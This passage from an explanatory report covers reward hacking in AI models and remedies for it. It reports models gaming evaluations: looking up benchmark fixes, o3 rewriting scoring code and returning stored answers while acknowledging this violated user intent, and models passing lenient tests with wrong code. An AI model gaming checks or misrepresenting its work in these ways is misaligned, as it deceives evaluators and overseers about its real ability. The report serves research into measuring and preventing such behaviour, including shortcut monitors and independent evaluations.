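The 63 percent of successes in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix include many that it could have achieved honestly. The model passed 87.1 percent of the tasks, so passes with a looked-up fix made up about 55 percent of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1). Closing off the routes it had used to find fixes lowered its score by only 14 points. If the other tasks were unaffected, it still solved about three quarters of the tasks for which it had previously looked up the answer. Looking up a fix is often quicker than working it out, so a model may do it even when it could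 have solved the problem itself.

The drop in score is therefore a better measure of how misleading the benchmark was, but it is still an estimate. The stricter set-up also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, which would make the drop too large. The models may have remembered some fixes from training, which would make it too small. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that models tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

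Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard score | Score with routes closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
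| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points on the standard version of the benchmark and by 6 points when the routes for looking up fixes are closed. The newer model is better, but more than half of its apparent advantage came from conditions that allowed it to look up fixes. With those routes closed, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort that Cursor tested.

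Newer Claude models had larger drops, but the GPT models did not follow this trend, so capability alone does not explain the difference. The drop also did not increase steadily with reasoning effort. For Opus 4.8, it was 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort.

Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug has done the job well, but a model that does the same gives little evidence that it can fix new bugs. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model intended to cheat. It also warns that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of their instructions.

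Loopholes in a benchmark can change how models rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The company replaced it with a benchmark called DeepSWE. After the change, GPT-5.5, running in Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8, which scored 73. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so copying can't explain the whole change in ranking.

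### METR's evaluations

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has found models exploiting its tasks since at least 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how OpenAI's o3 altered scoring code or found answers that the scoring program had already computed. On one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program but wrote one that returned the stored answer, which made it look almost infinitely fast.

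METR detected exploits in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks, but in more than 30 percent on the RE-Bench tasks, over 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. METR suggests that this is because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

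Misunderstanding what the user wants does not explain all of this behaviour. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On other tasks, o3 said that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also tested different instructions on one task. o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 70 percent when asked not to "reward hack". Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the differences from the original prompt are only two or three runs and could be chance.

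These rates are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding exploits in an earlier Claude model's runs on RE-Bench: searching for unusually high scores and asking another model to read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two exploits, the score search alone found a third, and the transcript review alone found two more. Both methods may have missed others.

By 2026, exploits had become common enough to prevent METR from measuring a model's ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

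| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments gives the rate at which the model would succeed without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the work, although Cursor's results suggest that a model often can, while counting them as successes assumes that it always could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond its contemporaries.

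METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tasks, and the same is true of Cursor's tests. Both sets of results therefore show evaluations that misrepresent a model's ability, but they don't directly show a reward going wrong in training. METR regards the behaviour as evidence that the models learned to cheat during training on similar tasks. That is plausible, and the experiment with successive o3 checkpoints described earlier supports it, but an evaluation of a finished model can't rule out other explanations. The GPT-4o and goblin cases, *Maco-RL* and the MiMo experiment all involve behaviour that a training reward could reinforce. Poolside's case falls between these two groups, because a score outside training revealed a change that happened during training.

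### Errors in the tests

Unlike copying, which can only raise a score, faults in a benchmark's tests can also lower it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a 500-task benchmark that the company had helped clean up in 2024. The auditors chose 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4 percent of these tasks, the auditors found faults that made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

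Some tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Others checked features the description had left out. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three problems together, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. This selection also explains why nearly all the faults made tasks too hard, since a model would seldom keep failing a task whose tests accept wrong solutions.

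The same audit found that memorisation had also inflated some scores. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they must have seen this material in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description never properly specified, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. Memorisation helps more when tests are overly strict, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet requirements missing from the description. This evaluation failure can occur even when a model is not trained against the benchmark's score.

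OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. One task had the opposite fault, in that a correct solution would fail its tests. The original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark kept the tests from before they corrected this.

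OpenAI later did its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. The other faults, such as strict tests and misleading descriptions, mostly cause correct work to fail.

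These other faults affect roughly a quarter of the benchmark. If none of those tasks could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75 to 77 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent in Cursor's standard set-up and 73.0 percent with the look-up routes closed. This limit is approximate because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, but a score well above it is a reason to look for copying.

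The two kinds of error can distort comparisons between models instead of cancelling out. The formula given earlier for human approval, c × h + (1 − c) × f, also applies to test scores, with h and f now standing for the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the tests accept. If h is 80 percent and f is 20 percent, a model that is right 70 percent of the time scores 62 percent, and a model that is right 40 percent of the time scores 44 percent. The better model's score is too low, the worse model's is too high, and the difference between them shrinks from 30 points to 18. If one model is also better at finding the flaws in lenient tests, f is higher for that model, and the ranking can be wrong too.

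### Wrong fixes in training data

A lenient test does more damage when developers use it to select training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had selected 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks, each because its code passed the tests. This is the same kind of selection as best-of-n sampling.

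Rajan took 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix and ran both versions on the same inputs. In 19.4 percent of cases, the two versions gave different results on an input that the task described. Some differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. An AI reviewer judged that 60 of the attempts, or 6.9 percent, were wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. In two independent AI reviews, the figure was 6.4 percent if both had to agree and 10.5 percent if one was enough. No person checked these verdicts.

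One of the wrong fixes made an exception for the exact case that the test used, much as the SpecBench compiler stored the outputs for the visible tests. Another removed security checks from a login system. Training on such examples teaches a model to imitate them, but Rajan did not measure whether this made the finished model write worse code.

Rajan also asked AI models to write code that would pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8 percent. Both models could see part of the reference fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 percent. The tests were the same each time, so the share of tasks that can be exploited depends on the model attempting them as well as on the tests. Some of the solutions that behaved differently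 may have been valid alternatives.

Repairing a benchmark may not remove the problem. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and still found 23 that accepted wrong code.

### How common the failures are

A task that can be exploited will not necessarily be exploited. Rajan found that 9 of 112 tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark accepted deliberately wrong code, but only 12 of the 1,344 passing solutions he checked from leading models (0.9 percent) were confirmed as wrong. He treats this as a minimum. Another audit he cites, which used other models and a different standard of proof, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. These estimates are too far apart to establish what share of passing solutions is wrong, even for one well-studied benchmark.

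Incident reports are even less useful for estimating how often failures happen, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Poolside investigated because a 20-point jump on one benchmark was implausible, but a 2-point jump might have passed as progress. Companies also have little reason to write about reward signals that worked as intended. People outside OpenAI don't know how many signals the company has tried, so they can't calculate a failure rate from the GPT-4o and goblin cases.

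The reports also don't show what would have happened under another training signal. OpenAI did not publish an otherwise identical version of the GPT-4o update trained without the thumbs ratings. It removed the goblin reward, filtered the training data and retired the Nerdy personality at around the same time, so the separate effects of these changes are unknown. Cursor came closest by testing the same models with and without access to the fixes, but it changed only the test conditions. A model trained from the start without such access might have become better at solving the problems itself, or might have found another shortcut. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on different signals and compare them on a test that was not part of either signal.

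## Trials of remedies: restraining the optimiser and improving the signal

A developer whose system games its score can either optimise the score less or improve it. The argument for improving it has five steps:

1. An optimiser chooses between outputs by score alone, so it favours an overrated output as readily as a good one.
2. A stronger optimiser reaches rarer outputs, and with them rarer scoring errors.
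3. Optimising less avoids some of these errors, but it doesn't reveal which outputs the score overrates. It also gives up good outputs that only more optimisation would have found.
4. Lasting gains therefore need a score with fewer errors within the optimiser's reach.
5. Developers can't list the errors that remain, so they also need a separate check that the system did the task.

If this is right, restraining the optimiser should preserve the gains a proxy can deliver but not add to them, while improving the signal should raise true performance even with the same optimiser.

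### Penalties and limits

The usual way to restrain the optimiser is a KL penalty. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it did no better than early stopping, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Restraint can also limit real improvement. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available from training on the true reward.

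A limit also has to constrain the system's behaviour. Wahi points out that capping the number of samples in best-of-n sampling also caps the KL divergence. Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits to it does not, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition may hardly affect it. One advantage of prompts is that people can read them and notice problems such as copied test answers.

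### Softer selection

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* applies this idea, known as the winner's curse, to best-of-n sampling. One remedy is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks output i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ)

where rᵢ is its proxy reward. At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n.

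Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the n or λ at which average true reward stops rising. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top scorers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. Tuned selection also avoided the decline in true reward with reward models trained on a gold model's preferences. When a proxy was always at odds with the gold model, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

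HedgeTune first converts scores to percentile ranks, and the earlier one-in-a-thousand example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 samples include one worthless output with a score of 10. With raw scores and λ = 1, soft selection still picks it about 93 percent of the time. Ranking removes its large lead. With ranks and λ = 100, soft selection picks it about 10 percent of the time, and the average quality is about 2.3. That is no better than drawing 100 samples and keeping the best, so softening the selection has much the same effect as drawing fewer samples.

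Either way, the developer needs true scores to find the right setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The method therefore depends on a better signal, which the developer uses to decide how far to trust the cheaper one.

### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, hoping that the group would be harder to exploit than a single model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes one version that used the lowest score from any model and another that subtracted a penalty that grew with the models' disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such cautious scoring can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when the preference labels are noisy.

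The benefit of taking the lowest score from several reward models depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose that each of five models overrates one answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer once in 100,000. If they learned the same error from the same data, all five overrate an answer as often as one does, so taking the lowest score doesn't help.

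Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that real ensembles fall between these extremes. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage, and both beat a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even in the more varied ensembles, because every member made similar errors.

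### Worst cases and uncertain rewards

Liu and colleagues restrain the policy by training it to maximise the worst-case bound given earlier, which covers every true reward with an assumed correlation to the proxy. In the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, this method had better worst-case results than the older penalty and a competitive average true reward. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the starting policy and had a lower worst-case result than the new method.

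The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it measures the quantity that the method optimises, at the same assumed correlation. In a more informative comparison, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations and tested the finished policies on them. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the new method had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. Part of the improvement came from estimating the distance between policies more accurately, which also improved results with the older penalty.

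Developers don't know the real correlation. Liu and colleagues chose the values that gave the best worst-case result, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists. If the assumed correlation is too low, the set of possible rewards becomes so broad that the policy may be overcautious.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of actions whose reward seems uncertain:

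adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

Here σ₁ is the disagreement among several value estimates, σ₂ is the disagreement among simulated human raters, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that awarded points, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. An agent with the discount entered them 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer.

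The average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Most of the lost reward came from traps, so losing it was not a failure. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.2 doesn't show that the agent was doing the task. It could also have avoided the traps by standing still. The method also assumes that uncertainty is greatest where the reward is most wrong. As with ensembles, if all the estimates and raters overrate the same behaviour, they don't disagree and the discount disappears.

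### One trainer, several verifiers

Testing the second prediction, that a better signal helps under the same optimiser, requires an experiment that changes only the signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports one, using a task where a computer can calculate the true reward. A rule-based program decides whether to allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the target domain. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a computer can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

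A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions by citing features. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of necessary features that the model cited). Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of the model for 150 steps with the same algorithm but different verifiers, then measured the true reward on rule sets held out of training. Every copy started at 0.73. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

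| Verifier used in training | How often it prefers the worse explanation | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| AI judge | 9% | 0.87 |
| Exact calculation with 15% random noise per feature | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 50% | 0.71 |

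Better signals produced better explanations, and the worst ones left the model worse than before training. The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave full marks for citing nearly everything, so the model padded its explanations. By the end of one run, this verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true reward was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random noise lowered the true reward too, but the noisy score also fell, so it didn't falsely suggest progress.

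A verifier that lacked one of the rules did no measurable harm, because it still ranked explanations almost correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend auditing a verifier before training by checking how often it prefers the worse of two outputs and whether it tends to score too high. The audit predicted how their runs would fail. But it included padded explanations, and a developer who hadn't thought of padding would have missed the problem. That may be why their results look more encouraging than those of Raychev and colleagues, whose more accurate judges often trained worse policies.

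The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. In ten replications with other software and settings, the sufficiency verifier always did worse than the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller losses. All the models they trained had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

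### Better signals for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes attempts to improve the reward signal used to train commercial models, where nobody can calculate the true reward. It assesses signals on three qualities: whether they are cheap enough for training, how much of the user's intent they capture, and whether they remain reliable under optimisation. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture little of the intent. AI judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and expert review costs too much to use at scale.

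The team trains coding agents on bugs from public software projects and rewards them for passing each project's tests. Its first step was to remove bad tasks. Some task descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests had nothing to do with the description. An AI judge examined each task's files and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Measured against human labels, the best version of the judge identified 87 percent of the tasks with matching tests, and 76 percent of the tasks it approved did match.

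Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a low success rate partly reflected faults in the tasks and not just their difficulty. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

The second step dealt with how agents reached their solutions. The team had already removed later project history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. A review of attempts found that tampering with tests was no longer associated with higher success, though agents may also have tampered more often on hard tasks. Agents looked up the finished solution in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72 percent of those passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

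The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and opened files. If the record matches a known shortcut, such as opening the original fix, training reduces that attempt's reward. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer checks a sample of new attempts and adds any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list.

The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one the monitor didn't flag. Clean and flagged passes add up to the ordinary pass rate.

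| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

In the unmonitored run, the ordinary pass rate could stay high late in training while the clean rate fell sharply. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have concluded that monitoring made the model almost 8 points worse.

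### The clean rate as a proxy

The same monitor helped train the model and decided which passes counted as clean. The clean rate is therefore a proxy that training has optimised, and any shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as clean. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success during training. Updating the list reduces the risk of missing shortcuts, but the 0.56 percent figure includes only those the monitor recognised.

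The rise in clean passes also doesn't show how much better the model became at programming, because a model that looks up a fix might have been able to write one. Without looking up fixes, the unmonitored model could have solved anywhere from 40 percent of the tasks, if it could have solved none of the flagged ones, to 69 percent, if it could have solved them all. The monitored model's 61 percent lies within that range. In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 could still solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. If that fraction held here, the unmonitored model could have solved about 62 percent without looking up fixes, and monitoring would have changed its methods but not its ability. This is only a possibility, because the two models are very different. Running both versions of the Qwen model with every route to the fixes closed would settle whether monitoring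 made it better at programming.

Other remedies also depend on recognising shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested four interventions on a 7-billion-parameter model, and all four reduced reward hacking to below 20 percent. Only penalising hacks during reinforcement learning and removing them from the training examples used beforehand preserved performance on the real task. Every intervention needed some access to the true reward or to information about which outputs were hacks.

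### Judging web pages by using them

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. The Qwen Team first used an AI judge that read the page's code, looked at screenshots and worked through a checklist of about 26 items. The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning compares individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well can still give a poor training signal.

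Models trained against such judges learned to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score. The team replaced them with a judge that uses the page. One model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and another model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Extra code that changes nothing on the page then adds little to the score. Under this judge, code length stayed stable and the test score rose higher than under the judges that relied on code and screenshots.

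The team also generated four pages per task, used the interactive judge to select examples, and trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on them. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, which is a more independent check than a score from another AI judge. But the team didn't report the same test with examples chosen by the older judge, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from having the judge interact with the pages.

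### Users and AI agents as verifiers

The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers because the assistant is trying to carry out their intent. It collected about 125,000 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, and an AI judge labelled each user message as approval, rejection or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 percent of messages were negative and 3.5 percent positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request. The team then used a training method that made approved behaviour more likely and rejected behaviour less likely. This raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for ordinary imitation. On an internal benchmark, the pass rate rose from 14.8 to 28.1 percent.

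User feedback had the opposite effect in the GPT-4o update, where it probably encouraged flattery. The difference may be that engineers soon find out whether code works. The Qwen Team also measured the result by testing finished code, so it would have noticed a model that pleased users without fixing anything.

To grade whole software projects, the team asked an AI agent to write and use its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions and gave good scores to projects that couldn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4 percent of cases, up from 57.9 percent, but another, more detailed set of instructions lowered the figure to 59.6 percent.

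A model trained on about 9,100 projects that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark of such tasks, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects. A model trained on all 19,050 projects, without the evaluator, scored 24.8. When examples are plentiful, a developer may gain more by using all of them than by selecting among them.

### Repairing a reward with feedback

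A designer's reward is often right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a little. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and add a learned correction. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show a person its behaviour next to that of a reference policy, and ask which is better.
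3. Adjust the correction so that the reward agrees with the answers.

Training keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, training mainly lowers the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one, which suits rewards that fail by overrating something. The comparisons are also relevant because they cover the behaviour that the current reward encourages.

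In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a gridworld, the final policies did at least as well as those from every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. The final policies also did better than the reference policy in all four simulations, so the method didn't require a good reference policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. True performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually declined in the insulin simulator. The repair had removed the errors that the policies had exploited by then, and further optimisation exposed others. The simulated answers came from the true reward, with some random error but none of the consistent mistakes people make when a bad result looks good.

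### Building an end-to-end evaluation

None of these signals is reliable enough to use without a separate check. One such check is an end-to-end evaluation, which measures whether the system did the whole task, using a method that wasn't part of training or selection.

Selection includes choosing between checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the evaluation measures each with an independent error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The developer should choose the checkpoint using one set of tasks and report its score on another.

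The tasks should resemble complete pieces of work, because SpecBench's hidden tests showed that parts that pass separately can fail together. An overall score can still hide a fault. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything got the highest combined score, 0.779, even though its precision tied for the lowest. So many features mattered in these policies that citing extra ones raised the score. Reporting precision and recall separately exposed the problem.

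People should also read samples of the optimised system's outputs, because flaws are much easier to find there than in ordinary outputs. In the one-in-a-thousand example, most of the outputs chosen at n = 1,000 are flawed, so reading ten is almost certain to reveal the problem. If a flaw affects only 3 percent of the optimised outputs, reading 100 gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The reader must be able to recognise the flaw, and for difficult work that may require an answer key or more time than Wen and colleagues' evaluators had.

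Evaluations also become less useful over time. Solutions leak onto the web, and an evaluator that could separate good programs from bad ones may not separate excellent ones from good ones. The Qwen Team therefore argues that verifiers have to develop along with the models they check. But if developers fix the reward each time an evaluation reveals a fault, the evaluation starts to guide training, so they need to keep some tasks unused until the end. Running the old and new versions of an evaluation on the same model shows how much of any change in scores comes from the evaluation itself.

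### Objections

Wahi accepts that an end-to-end evaluation is only another proxy, calls true reward an idealisation, and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Even the exact reward in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment relies on a program to recognise which features an explanation cites. But a flawed measure does much less harm if nothing optimises it, because training favours outputs that the reward scores too highly, not outputs that only the evaluation scores too highly. The evaluation loses this advantage if it shares errors with the reward, as two AI judges might.

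The Qwen Team takes the objection further and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. It cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem, as explained earlier, doesn't show that reward hacking is inevitable. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program, but doesn't rule out checking a particular program. The team's advice to keep renewing verifiers doesn't depend on either theorem.

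Cost is a more serious objection. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that using an extra reward model or AI judge during training takes more memory and computation. The Qwen Team's web judge plans all its actions at once because letting an agent explore each page freely would cost too much and make the scores less stable. But a separate evaluation needs far fewer judgements than training. A training run of 400 steps with 256 outputs each needs over 100,000 scores, while 400 independent tasks are enough to measure a pass rate of around 60 percent with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Developers can therefore afford to evaluate with a check that would be too expensive to use as a reward. That standard error is still too large to detect a 1-point decline, and 400 long tasks that need expert review remain expensive.

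A third objection is that more capable models may solve the problem themselves, since they are sometimes better at following what people meant. In SpecBench, stronger models passed more of the hidden tests. Capable models also make better judges. When evaluating whole projects, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best candidate 70 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a model that understands the intent can still learn to ignore it if something else earns more reward. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, training made the largest model use exploits more, even as it became better at recognising them.
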